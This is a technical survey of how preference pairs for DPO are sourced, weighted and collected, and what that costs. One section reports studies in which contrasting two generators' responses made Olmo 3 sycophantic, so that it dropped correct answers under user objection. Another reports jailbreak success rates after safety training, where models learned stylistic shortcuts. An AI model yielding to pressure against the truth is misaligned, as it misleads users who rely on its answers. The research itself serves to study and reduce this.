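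The way responses are selected can also favour off-policy data. Sun and colleagues drew only two on-policy responses per prompt, but their UltraFeedback pairs contained the response that GPT-4 had scored highest out of four and a random one from the rest. Zephyr's large gain from off-policy data may be partly due to this difference in selection. To isolate the effect of the data's source, an experiment would have to draw the same number of responses from each source, match their quality and apply the same selection rule to both.

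## Preference pairs written by other models

Many developers take both responses in a preference pair from models other than the one they are training. In the simplest version, one model writes every chosen response and a weaker model writes every rejected one, so nobody has to judge the pairs. Researchers disagree about what makes such pairs useful. Some results suggest that the chosen response has to be good, while others suggest that it only has to be clearly better than the rejected one.

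### The quality of the chosen response

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* makes the case for good chosen responses. It starts with a formula for the policy that DPO would reach if training minimised the loss completely. Suppose the chosen responses to a prompt come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones, independently, from $\pi_l$. Then:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

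The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to". A response gains weight if it is more common among chosen responses than rejected ones. Suppose 20% of the chosen answers about the wine stain recommend salt, and 10% of the rejected ones do. The ratio is 2, so DPO doubles the weight of that answer if $\beta$ is 1, and multiplies it by $2^{10}$, or 1,024, if $\beta$ is 0.1. The formula doesn't require judges to follow the Bradley-Terry model.

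The researchers infer that the chosen responses limit how good the model can become. If $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model writes the rejected responses, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel, and the trained model reproduces $\pi_w$, the distribution of the chosen responses.

To test this, they used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to rank five responses to each prompt. They then ran DPO on different combinations, starting from the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tulu 3. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs. The starting model scored 12.7%.

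| Chosen and rejected responses | Open Assistant prompts | UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Low over worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |
| Medium over worst | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| High over worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| Best over worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| Best over low | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| Best over medium | 19.3% | 34.2% |
| Best over high | 19.6% | 33.6% |

With UltraFeedback prompts, improving the chosen response added up to 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected one added at most 2.9. But improving only the chosen response also widens the quality gap between the two, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which they improved both responses and kept the gap roughly constant. This added 7.1 points for pairs with small gaps and 8.7 for pairs with large ones. Keeping the chosen responses the same and widening the gap with worse rejected ones raised the win rate by only 0.8 and 1.4 points.

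They also analysed pairs that combine a fixed outside response, as chosen, with a fresh sample from the current policy, as rejected. Early in training, when all pairs have about the same weight, the updates that lower the probability of rejected responses cancel out on average, because the mean of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own samples is zero. Training is then approximately supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, with a small penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the experiments, this kind of DPO reached 37.6% on UltraFeedback prompts, and plain imitation of the same chosen responses reached 35.8%. The model learns almost nothing from the rejected responses, even though they are on-policy.

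A small share of on-policy responses helped in ordinary DPO. A mixture containing 10% on-policy data raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor.

### Learning from the difference

Other experiments show that a model can improve even if both responses are worse than its own. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, attribute this to the difference in quality between the two responses, which they call the delta. They demonstrated it first with formatting. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer, and they trained it on answers with only two or three:

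| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitating answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings over two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings over three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three headings over three | 6.1 |

Imitation trained the model towards using three headings. DPO trained it to use more headings without limit, and it ended up turning nearly every word into a heading.

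For a realistic test, they replaced the preference data of Tulu 3. The original recipe takes responses from strong models, some with about 70 billion parameters, and has GPT-4o score them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but used two small models from the same family, and always treated the larger model's response as chosen. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks:

| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Tulu 3 8B after DPO |
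|---|---|---|
| None (the SFT model) | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| The original Tulu 3 data | Several models | 63.0 |

The best of the small pairs matched the original data, although GPT-4o rated its chosen responses lower, at 3.98 out of 5 compared with 4.44. Choosing responses by model size also worked about as well as using a judge. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave a similar score of 62.9. For OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI, the same Qwen pair again matched the original preference data.

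Training on preference pairs of weak responses can improve a model even when imitating the chosen responses makes it worse. In a pilot experiment, researchers removed strong models' responses from UltraFeedback and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. Its average score on eight benchmarks was 63.9 before this training, 56.1 after it learned to imitate the chosen responses, and 64.5 after DPO on the pairs.

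They also proved a version of the result for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Its quality depends on the angle between its weights and the correct ones. The cosine of this angle is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Suppose a student has a cosine of 0.8 and its two teachers have 0.3 and 0.1. Training moves the student towards the first teacher and away from the second. The teachers differ by 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 along the correct direction, so the step helps even though both are much worse than the student. Their errors also push the student sideways, but if there are many weights, these errors are usually almost unrelated to the student's own, and a limited amount of training improves the student overall.

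### Whether the two findings conflict

The formula in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* already allows for delta learning. Suppose that answers can be poor, fair or good, and that $\beta$ is 1:

| | Poor | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Chosen responses | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Rejected responses from a weak model | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| After DPO on these pairs | 2% | 25% | 74% |
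| After DPO with rejected responses from the model itself | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| After DPO with the weak model's pairs reversed | 34% | 43% | 23% |

Only 30% of the chosen responses are good, but that is three times the share among the rejected responses, which a weak model wrote. DPO therefore raises the share of good answers from the model being trained from 50% to 74%. If that model writes the rejected responses itself, the same chosen responses lower its share to 30%. The share of good answers among the chosen responses is an upper limit for the model in this special case, but not in general.

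Geng and colleagues found a similar pattern in practice. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer a 3-billion-parameter model's responses to its own, its average score fell from 63.9 to 63.2. Training it to prefer its own responses raised the score to 64.3.

They also found that the quality of the chosen responses matters up to a point. They paired seven Qwen 2.5 models in all 21 possible ways and trained Tulu 3 8B on the responses from each pair. Results improved as the average difference in quality between the responses grew, then levelled off at a difference of about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Chosen responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which was much weaker than Tulu, gave smaller gains than the difference would predict. Once the model writing the chosen responses was about as good as Tulu, using a stronger one added little.

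Two pairings of models made Tulu worse than it had been before DPO. In both, the largest Qwen model wrote the chosen responses, and a model with 32 or 14 billion parameters wrote the rejected ones. The probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO suppressed good behaviour because the rejected responses were so much better than Tulu's own.

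The choice of benchmark explains some of the remaining disagreement. The gains of 7.1 and 8.7 points from improving the chosen responses are in win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which tests only chat. On the other three benchmarks in that experiment, the gains were between 0.7 and 3.1 points. Geng and colleagues average AlpacaEval 2 with 10 other benchmarks, so a large improvement in chat barely changes their result. The quality differences within the pairs in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* may also have been large enough to be on the plateau already, though the two studies score quality on different scales.

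The findings are therefore mostly compatible. The two responses in each pair need to differ clearly, and the chosen one should be at least roughly as good as the model's own responses. Improving the chosen responses beyond that seems to help mainly with chat.

### The Olmo 3 recipe

The Olmo 3 team (Ettinger and colleagues) used delta learning for a complete family of models. For the reasoning version, they collected 200,000 prompts. Qwen3-32B wrote every chosen response, and Qwen3-0.6B, about one-fiftieth the size, wrote every rejected one. Both models produced a chain of reasoning before the answer. Having a judge score responses from a pool of models would have required many different models that show their reasoning, and few open ones were available.

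The team filtered the chosen responses for unsuitable topics and for statements about the model's identity. It didn't filter the rejected ones, because their mistakes may provide a useful contrast.

When the team trained the model to imitate Qwen3-32B's responses instead, its performance fell. The model had already been through a long SFT stage, so it may have had little left to learn from imitating responses of that quality. DPO on the same responses helped because it also used the contrast with the weaker model's responses.

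Olmo 3 Instruct combines this method with judged pairs. The mixture for the 7-billion-parameter version, as Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, describe it, has three parts:

- 125,000 pairs from the two Qwen models
- 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from the responses of 23 open models
- 10,000 pairs from longer conversations

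Ettinger and colleagues report that the Qwen pairs and the judged pairs brought complementary gains.

### Style as a shortcut

If one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, any difference between their habits helps predict the label. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) worked out how accurate such a prediction is.

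Suppose the model behind the chosen responses uses bullet points in 80% of its answers, and the other model uses them in 30%. A classifier sees only whether each response has bullet points. It picks the response that has them, and guesses if both or neither do:

| Bullet points | Probability | Share the classifier gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the chosen response | 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% | All |
| Only in the rejected response | 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% | None |
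| In both | 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% | Half |
| In neither | 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% | Half |

The classifier is right in 56% + 12% + 7%, or 75%, of cases without reading a word of the content. In general, if $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the rates at which the two models use the feature, and each writes its response independently, the accuracy is:

$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac12\big[p_c\,p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(p_c - p_r)$$

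If the rejected responses use the feature more often, the classifier can look for its absence instead, so the full formula for its accuracy is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce this accuracy.

An overall average can also hide the problem. Suppose one model uses bullet points in 90% of its mathematics answers and 10% of its programming answers, and the other model does the reverse. If the dataset has equal numbers of mathematics and programming answers, the two models have the same overall rate, so bullet points appear uninformative. Within each subject, however, the presence or absence of bullet points predicts the label with 90% accuracy.

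In a large pool of models, a model that often uses bullet points writes the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected response in others. If style is unrelated to quality, these cases balance, and the accuracy of predicting the chosen response from style drops to 50%. It stays higher if better models in the pool also tend to have a different style, such as longer answers. Two samples from the same model are equally likely to use bullet points, so only the selection of the pair can introduce a style difference. This advantage of on-policy data doesn't depend on how close the responses are to the current policy.

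Responses from real model pairs differ a great deal in length and formatting. Qwen3-4B wrote a longer response than Qwen3-0.6B 82% of the time, while in a pooled dataset the chosen response was longer 55% of the time. Curci and colleagues also trained a classifier on 11 formatting features of answers to school mathematics problems, without using length. It separated chosen from rejected responses perfectly for one pair of models and scored 83% for another, on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

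#### Pooled and single-pair data

To see whether this affects training, they started with the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, which comes from many models and an AI judge. They then replaced the responses with ones from a single pair of models and tried five such pairs. For some models, they also made a version with nine generators and no judge, which uses the generators' benchmark scores to decide which response is chosen. The table shows changes in average benchmark scores after DPO:

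| Trained model | Pool with a judge | Average of five single pairs | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | +4.80 | −0.14 | |
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

The pooled data did better in every row. But its pairs also involved a judge, so the variety of generators is not the only possible reason. Adding generators without a judge closed between 16% and 39% of the gap for three models and didn't help Mistral.

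During training, models ranked the single-pair responses correctly about 27 points more often than the pooled ones, but improved less on benchmarks. We would expect this if the models were learning the style difference. Curci and colleagues didn't remove the style differences and retrain, so the evidence that style caused the poor results is indirect.

It is also unclear why single pairs worked so well for Geng and colleagues. They used different generators and larger SFT models than Curci and colleagues, who mostly trained finished chat models. The training settings may also matter. Curci and colleagues found that single-pair data often needed a very low learning rate to avoid damaging the model, and such a low rate would also limit the model's gains. Both studies used small models.

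### Sycophancy from neutral data

A difference between two generators can also change how a model behaves in situations that the data doesn't include. Blank and colleagues studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects to it. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all the models in the study could answer. They then objected in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?", without suggesting another answer, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong one:

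| Training of Olmo 3 7B | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.5% |
| DPO on the full dataset | 31.6% |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs | 38.1% |
| DPO on the judged pairs | 21.1% |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |
| Imitating the chosen responses in the full dataset | 21.3% |

(The text of the paper gives 35% for the Qwen pairs, but the table of results has 38.1%.)

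The rate stayed at about 33% after the reinforcement learning stage that followed DPO. The reversed labels show that the direction of the preference caused the increase, since the prompts and responses were the same. But reversal also lowered the model's accuracy on the full set of questions from 56% to 39%, partly because the model often failed to give a usable answer, so it isn't a practical remedy.

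#### No obvious examples in the data

The data contained nothing that would obviously teach this behaviour. Only 4% of the pairs came from multi-turn conversations. A search of these pairs found 11 in which the user corrected a fact, and none rewarded false agreement.

The researchers also had an AI judge check every pair for agreement with the user, which was about equally common in chosen (5.9%) and rejected (6.4%) responses. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, that response was the chosen one 10.6% of the time, so the data appeared to discourage sycophancy.

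#### A difference between the generators

The likely source is the difference between the two Qwen models. On the same test, Qwen3-32B gave in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6% of the time, a ratio of about 22.5. DPO's ideal policy depends on the ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities, so Blank and colleagues used the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates, which is 3.1 here, to predict the outcome.

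Across 15 models trained on pairs from different generators, the log ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in sycophancy. Olmo 3 7B also became much more sycophantic than Qwen3-32B itself, just as the Llama model in the formatting experiment wrote far more than three headings.

Larger models were usually more sycophantic in these tests, so the ratio could partly reflect a difference in ability. OLMo 2 7B and 32B help to separate the two explanations because the larger model was less sycophantic. The 7B model gave in 46.4% of the time and the 32B model 27.1%. The trained model's rate was 17.9% when the 7B model wrote the chosen responses and 11.9% when the 32B model did.

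The effect also occurs with methods other than DPO and models other than Olmo. Six other methods that contrast good responses with bad ones raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO did. Tulu 3's original preference data, which comes from a judged pool, reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's sycophancy rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the Tulu prompts but used the two Qwen models' responses, the rate rose to 27.0% instead.

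#### Attempts to filter it out

Blank and colleagues deleted 60,000 preference pairs with little effect on sycophancy, which suggests that a few bad examples were not responsible for it. To choose the pairs, they compared the model's internal activity before and after DPO to find the direction of the change, then looked for pairs whose two responses differed in the same direction. In earlier work, deleting 30,000 pairs chosen this way had reduced another unwanted behaviour by 63%.

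A second method selected the 25,000 pairs that best matched an instruction to yield to social pressure. With Olmo's normal training settings, these pairs made the model no more sycophantic than 25,000 random pairs did. Sycophancy instead grew with the size of the dataset, from 14.3% after 10,000 random Qwen pairs to 27.3% after 50,000 and 33.0% after 100,000. Each pair seems to contribute a little, so inspecting individual pairs is unlikely to reveal the problem.

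Blank and colleagues recommend using generators that are about equally sycophantic, or a judged pool. A developer can compare the generators before training by running the test on them, but this only reveals differences in behaviours the developer has thought to test.

The test is narrow. Some of the objections are orders, such as "Correct yourself immediately", so part of the increase may be greater obedience. The researchers also tried six objections that named a specific wrong answer. The SFT model already gave in to these 97.5% of the time, so DPO could have raised that rate by at most 2.5 percentage points.

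### Safety training on a model's own responses

If the model being trained writes both responses, differences in style between generators can't reveal which response is preferred. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that such pairs also produced safer models. They fine-tuned six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on general and safety data, then ran DPO on 10,000 safety prompts, with responses from different sources.

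They then sent each model 100 harmful requests. In their main measure, an attack succeeds if GPT-4o gives the response the worst of five harmfulness ratings. A simpler measure looks for typical refusal phrases and counts an attack as successful if there are none. The table shows averages over the six models:

| Chosen and rejected responses | Success by GPT-4o's rating | Success by missing refusal phrases |
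|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of the model's own | 14% | 54% |
| Best and worst from 11 models | 22% | 36% |
| Original human-labelled pairs | 26% | 74% |
| Best and worst from six models of similar size | 28% | 63% |
| GPT-4o's response over the model's own | 54% | 77% |
| A larger model's response over the model's own | 55% | 85% |
| The dataset's preferred response over the model's own | 57% | 86% |

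All six models did best, or tied for best, in GPT-4o's ratings when trained on their own responses. The source of the responses hardly affected general abilities, as each model's average score on five standard tests varied by at most two points.

The three worst methods all treat the model's own response as rejected, whatever it contains. If the model correctly refuses a harmful request, DPO still trains it against that refusal. These methods therefore differ from the best one in label quality as well as in the source of the responses.

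Comparing the model's own responses with those from the pool of 11 models is fairer, because a reward model chose both responses in each case. The model's own responses had a lower attack rate by GPT-4o's rating, but a higher one by the refusal-phrase measure. GPT-4o's rating is probably the better guide, because a response can be harmless without containing a standard refusal. Still, the advantage over a large pool is much less certain than the advantage over a fixed outside response.

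#### Pairs that are too easy to tell apart

Wang and colleagues attribute the results to how easily a model can tell the chosen responses from the rejected ones. When the chosen responses came from GPT-4o and the rejected ones from the model itself, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a linear classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly. The model could therefore reduce the DPO loss by learning to sound like GPT-4o, without learning which requests to refuse. When both responses came from the model, the loss fell slowly and the classifier's scores for the two groups overlapped.

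The researchers couldn't identify the features responsible. In one set of tests, the preference pairs ranked the dataset's preferred responses above the model's own, and the attack rate was 51%. Matching the average lengths changed it to 49%, removing formatting marks changed it to 60%, and matching the responses' relevance to the prompt changed it to 53%. With 100 requests, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

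Pairs can also be too hard to separate. Across all the datasets, attack rates were lowest when the task was moderately difficult for the classifier. This may explain why on-policy pairs made models refuse less often in the experiment by Razin and colleagues, where most pairs consisted of two refusals. Using a reward model to pick the best and worst of several samples will more often pair a refusal with a harmful answer.

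### Terms of use

Developers also need permission to train on another model's output. In 2025, OpenAI's terms of use prohibited customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's terms had a similar rule. An AI judge's verdicts are output too, so these rules can affect a dataset even if open models wrote all the responses.

Licences for open models are usually more permissive. Qwen3's Apache 2.0 licence doesn't restrict what developers do with the model's output. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 lets developers train other models on its output, but the name of any such model they release must begin with "Llama". A pooled dataset may contain responses under several sets of terms, so a developer has to know which model wrote each response.

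## Collecting in rounds, and what it costs

A developer can reuse a dataset of other models' responses as often as its licence allows. Samples from the model being trained become off-policy as its weights change, so a developer who wants on-policy data has to keep collecting it, usually in rounds. In each round, the current model answers a batch of prompts, a judge compares the answers, and the developer trains the model on those comparisons before it answers the next batch.

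Each round costs money for generating responses (computing time) and for labelling them (pay for people, or computing time for an AI judge). It also takes time, because labellers can't compare responses until they have been generated, and the model can't train on the comparisons until the labellers have made them. Reusing the same data for several training runs lowers the cost per run.

### A worked budget

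Suppose a developer wants 50,000 comparisons for a model with 8 billion parameters, and can buy them all at once or in five rounds of 10,000. The prices here are round-number assumptions, not suppliers' quotes:

- Each pair has two responses of 500 tokens, and generation costs $1 per million tokens.
- A human label costs $5 and an AI label costs one cent.
- One pass over 50,000 pairs takes eight rented GPUs ten hours at $2.50 per GPU-hour, or $200. In the five-round plan, the developer restarts from the original model each time and trains on all the pairs so far, which makes 150,000 pairs in total.
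- Each round takes $2,000 of staff time to check the data and the new model.
- The human team labels 2,000 pairs a day. After each of the first four rounds, it waits two days on full pay for the next model.

| Cost | One dataset, human labels | Five rounds, human labels | One dataset, AI labels | Five rounds, AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Labelling | $250,000 | $250,000 | $500 | $500 |
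| Training | $200 | $600 | $200 | $600 |
| Staff time | $2,000 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Paid waiting | $0 | $80,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $252,250 | $340,650 | $2,750 | $11,150 |

With human labels, collecting in rounds raises the cost by 35%, almost entirely because labellers are paid while they wait between rounds. If they can do other work during that time, the increase falls to about 3%. With AI labels, collecting in rounds quadruples the cost, but the total is still small and is mostly staff time.

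Collecting fresh comparisons in rounds is worth the extra money if it improves the model more than spending that money on additional old comparisons would. With human labels, the extra $88,400 would buy about 18,000 more comparisons for the fixed dataset, so rounds are the better choice if matching their result would take more than about 68,000 old comparisons. With AI labels, the extra $8,400 would cover generating, labeling and training on 560,000 more old pairs. Those pairs may add little, since chat scores in the Olmo 3 experiments stopped improving at around 100,000 pairs.

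Reusing labels favours the fixed dataset. If the developer trains four models on the same 50,000 human labels, the cost falls to about $63,000 per model, while five fresh rounds for each model still cost $340,650. A common compromise is to train a reward model once on the human labels and use it to score fresh samples from every later model.

### Rounds with human labellers

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) is an early large example of collecting in rounds. Anthropic first collected about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 from attempts to provoke harmful answers. It then gathered another 52,000 helpfulness comparisons and 2,000 adversarial ones on responses that an early reward model had picked as the best of several. The last 22,000 helpfulness comparisons came from models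 already trained with reinforcement learning, which Anthropic replaced about once a week for five weeks.

Their reason was that the reward model had been trained on few very good responses and ranked them unreliably. Better models produced more of these responses. To check that the gain didn't come merely from more data, they trained one model on 44,000 of the original comparisons and another on 44,000 split equally among all three sources. Crowdworkers preferred the second model, but its data included the selected responses as well as the weekly ones, so the test doesn't isolate the value of weekly updates.

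Meta collected far more comparisons for Llama 2-Chat. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, report 1,418,091 in 14 weekly batches, the first with 5,561 comparisons and the last with 249,356. At the $5 per comparison assumed above, the labels alone would have cost about $7 million. To limit distribution shift, the team wanted comparisons from the latest chat model before each new stage of tuning.

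The Llama 2 team also found that discarding old samples can make a model worse at some tasks. They trained the third version only on the best responses from the second, and it got worse at writing rhyming poems, for example. The team then put the best responses from all earlier versions back into the training data.

Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe more automated arrangements. The Olmo 3 team assembled its preference dataset once, from other models' responses, and drew fresh samples in the reinforcement learning stage that followed. For Kimi K2, a large open model from 2025, Moonshot AI had the model answer open-ended requests and used a critic version of the same model to compare the answers against written criteria. The critic kept training on tasks with checkable answers so that its judgement developed alongside the model. OpenAI was still using ChatGPT users' ratings in 2025, but a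 programme like Llama 2's, with weekly human comparisons and published counts for each batch, is no longer the usual public example.

### Fresh samples with an AI judge

Online AI feedback shrinks a round to a single training step. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*:

1. The current model writes two responses to each prompt in a small batch.
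2. A larger language model reads both and picks the better one.
3. DPO, or a similar loss, updates the model on these pairs.
4. The updated model answers the next batch.

Human raters chose among summaries of Reddit posts produced by online DPO, offline DPO and two versions of reinforcement learning with a reward model, and they preferred those from online DPO more than 58% of the time. The developer can also change what the model learns by rewriting the judge's instructions. When Guo and colleagues asked the judge to favour short answers, the average length of the model's answers fell from about 120 tokens to about 40, and the model still beat its SFT starting point.

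The judge has to evaluate every pair, including those from a model that has barely changed since the previous step. The stages also run one after another, so some hardware is always idle unless the same machines run every stage.

### Training while the next samples are written

Using the same GPUs for training and generation is also slow, because software built for training generates text slowly. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that, for a 7-billion-parameter model, a specialised generation library wrote text 12 times as fast as a popular training library. They therefore gave each job its own GPUs. While the training GPUs update the model on one batch, the generation GPUs use the previous weights to write the next, so each batch comes from weights that are one update old when training reaches it.

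One experiment tested how much staleness a model can tolerate by having it write enough responses for $N$ updates at a time. Every update uses fresh samples when $N=1$, while at $N=64$ the model writes new samples only four times in a run of 256 updates. The task was again summarising Reddit posts, and a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgement.

PPO did best with fresh samples, about as well with $N=2$, and steadily worse as $N$ grew further. Its trade-off between win rate and distance from the starting model stayed the same, so old samples seemed to slow learning rather than change its direction. Online DPO was much more robust to old samples and was the only method that still learnt a reasonable amount at $N=64$. Drawing two responses per prompt, where PPO draws one, doesn't alone explain this robustness. Fine-tuning on the better of two samples, without contrasting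 it with the worse one, also gave poorer results as the samples got older.

Training on old samples hurt larger policies less. At 2.8 billion parameters, even the $N=64$ run ended close to the best result, while a 410-million-parameter model fell well short. Enlarging the reward model didn't help. The result is consistent with Tang and colleagues' earlier finding that short delays do little harm.

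The speed gains depended on the task:

| Model and task | Gain in training speed | Quality compared with synchronous training |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, summaries | About 25% | Same win rate |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general chat | About 40% | Same, as judged by GPT-4 |
| Rho 1B, school mathematics | 68% | Same accuracy |

A fixed reward model scored the summaries and chat responses, and a program checked the mathematics answers against known results, so none of this involved new human labels. The savings are therefore in computing time and would do little to reduce labelling costs. But the same idea could be applied to labelling. If labellers work on pairs from last week's model while this week's is training, they are no longer paid to wait, and the pairs are only slightly older.

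#### Longer delays

Asynchronous training has since spread to reasoning models, whose answers vary widely in length. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that a single slow answer can hold up a whole batch. GRPO makes this worse because, as *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, it can't update until the whole group of responses to a prompt is finished.

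Letting the delay grow creates a statistical problem. The usual correction multiplies each old sample's influence by its probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the old ones. After many updates, a few samples have huge ratios and dominate the rest. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

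If 100 samples all have a weight of 1, the effective size is 100. If one of them has a weight of 100 instead, the effective size falls to 3.9, and the batch is about as informative as four equally weighted samples. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable Asynchrony* that a collapse in effective size reliably predicts noisy updates. Their method lowers the learning rate when the effective size drops, and they report stable training on samples 128 steps old.

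Other work disagrees on whether old samples are a problem. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) overlaps generation and training but keeps every sample strictly on-policy, so it needs no correction. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), a simple off-policy method equalled or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and programming, and learnt more from each sample because it could reuse samples. These tasks have checkable answers, and old samples probably do less harm when the reward doesn't err than when it comes from a learned judge, whose mistakes depend on what the responses look like.

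### Periodic refreshes

Semi-online DPO updates the generator at fixed intervals. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe the procedure at Meta:

1. A copy of the current model writes several responses to each prompt in the next $s$ batches.
2. A reward model picks the best and worst response. For mathematics, a program picks a random correct answer and a random incorrect one.
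3. DPO makes $s$ updates while the copy stays unchanged.
4. The copy takes on the new weights, and the cycle repeats.

Setting $s$ to 1 gives fully online training, and never refreshing the copy gives ordinary offline DPO. Between refreshes, the copy can generate all the responses in parallel without waiting for the trainer.

The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems and on WildChat prompts. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 for the mathematics training. For the WildChat training, it shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by a GPT-4 model from late 2023, and scores on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, judged by GPT-4o.

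| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Refresh every 100 steps | 58.9% | | |
| Refresh every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Refresh every 5 steps | | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

Refreshing every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing at every step for mathematics, but was too unstable for chat. Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that semi-online and online training perform similarly. This holds for AlpacaEval 2, but on Arena-Hard the model trained with a refresh every ten steps scored seven points below the online one, well outside the margin of error.

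The offline run differs from the others in how often responses are repeated, as well as in how stale they are. The chat training used 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps, and one pass over the prompts took 32 steps. The offline model could therefore have seen the same responses up to 47 times, while the online model got new ones on every pass. Some of the offline deficit may come from this repetition. The study reports no measured time saving for semi-online training, since that depends on how a developer organises the hardware.

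### Giving old pairs different weights

If new samples are too expensive, a developer can pay more attention to the old pairs that the current model might have written. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, multiply each pair's DPO loss by two weights, one for each response. The simplest weight would be the response's probability, but that is minuscule for any long text. They use an average over tokens instead, and divide by how probable a typical sampled token would be at that point:

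$$w = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p_t}{q_t}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $p_t$ is the current policy's probability for token $t$. The method computes $q_t$ by squaring the probability of every possible token at that position and adding up the squares. The exponent $1/n$ makes the result a geometric average, so long responses aren't penalised for their length.

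The model's next word was going to be "blot" with a probability of 60%, "rinse" with 30% and "rub" with 10%, so the sum of squares is $0.36+0.09+0.01=0.46$. Dividing each probability by this sum gives "blot" a weight of 1.30, "rinse" 0.65 and "rub" 0.22. The division matters because a model spreads its probability more widely on some prompts than on others. Without it, even the model's own responses would get low weights wherever many continuations are reasonable.

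The weights change as the policy changes, but training doesn't optimize them directly, so the model can't lower its loss just by making a difficult pair improbable. The method adds almost no computation because DPO already computes the policy's token probabilities.

With UltraFeedback pairs, averaged over five runs, WPO achieved a length-controlled win rate of 24.4% on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, compared with 20.6% for DPO, and 33.8% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 28.2%. Adding the model's own responses to the data helped far more than WPO's reweighting did. With this mixture, ordinary DPO reached 37.9% on Mistral and 44.2% on Llama, and WPO reached 42.0% and 45.8%.

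*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that WPO does not correctly adjust for off-policy data, though WPO still consistently beat DPO in its experiments. A standard correction divides a response's probability under the current policy by its probability under the source that wrote it. WPO leaves out the source probability, so responses that the source frequently produced remain over-represented. WPO is better seen as a useful filter than as a simulation of on-policy training.

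### Choosing which comparisons to buy
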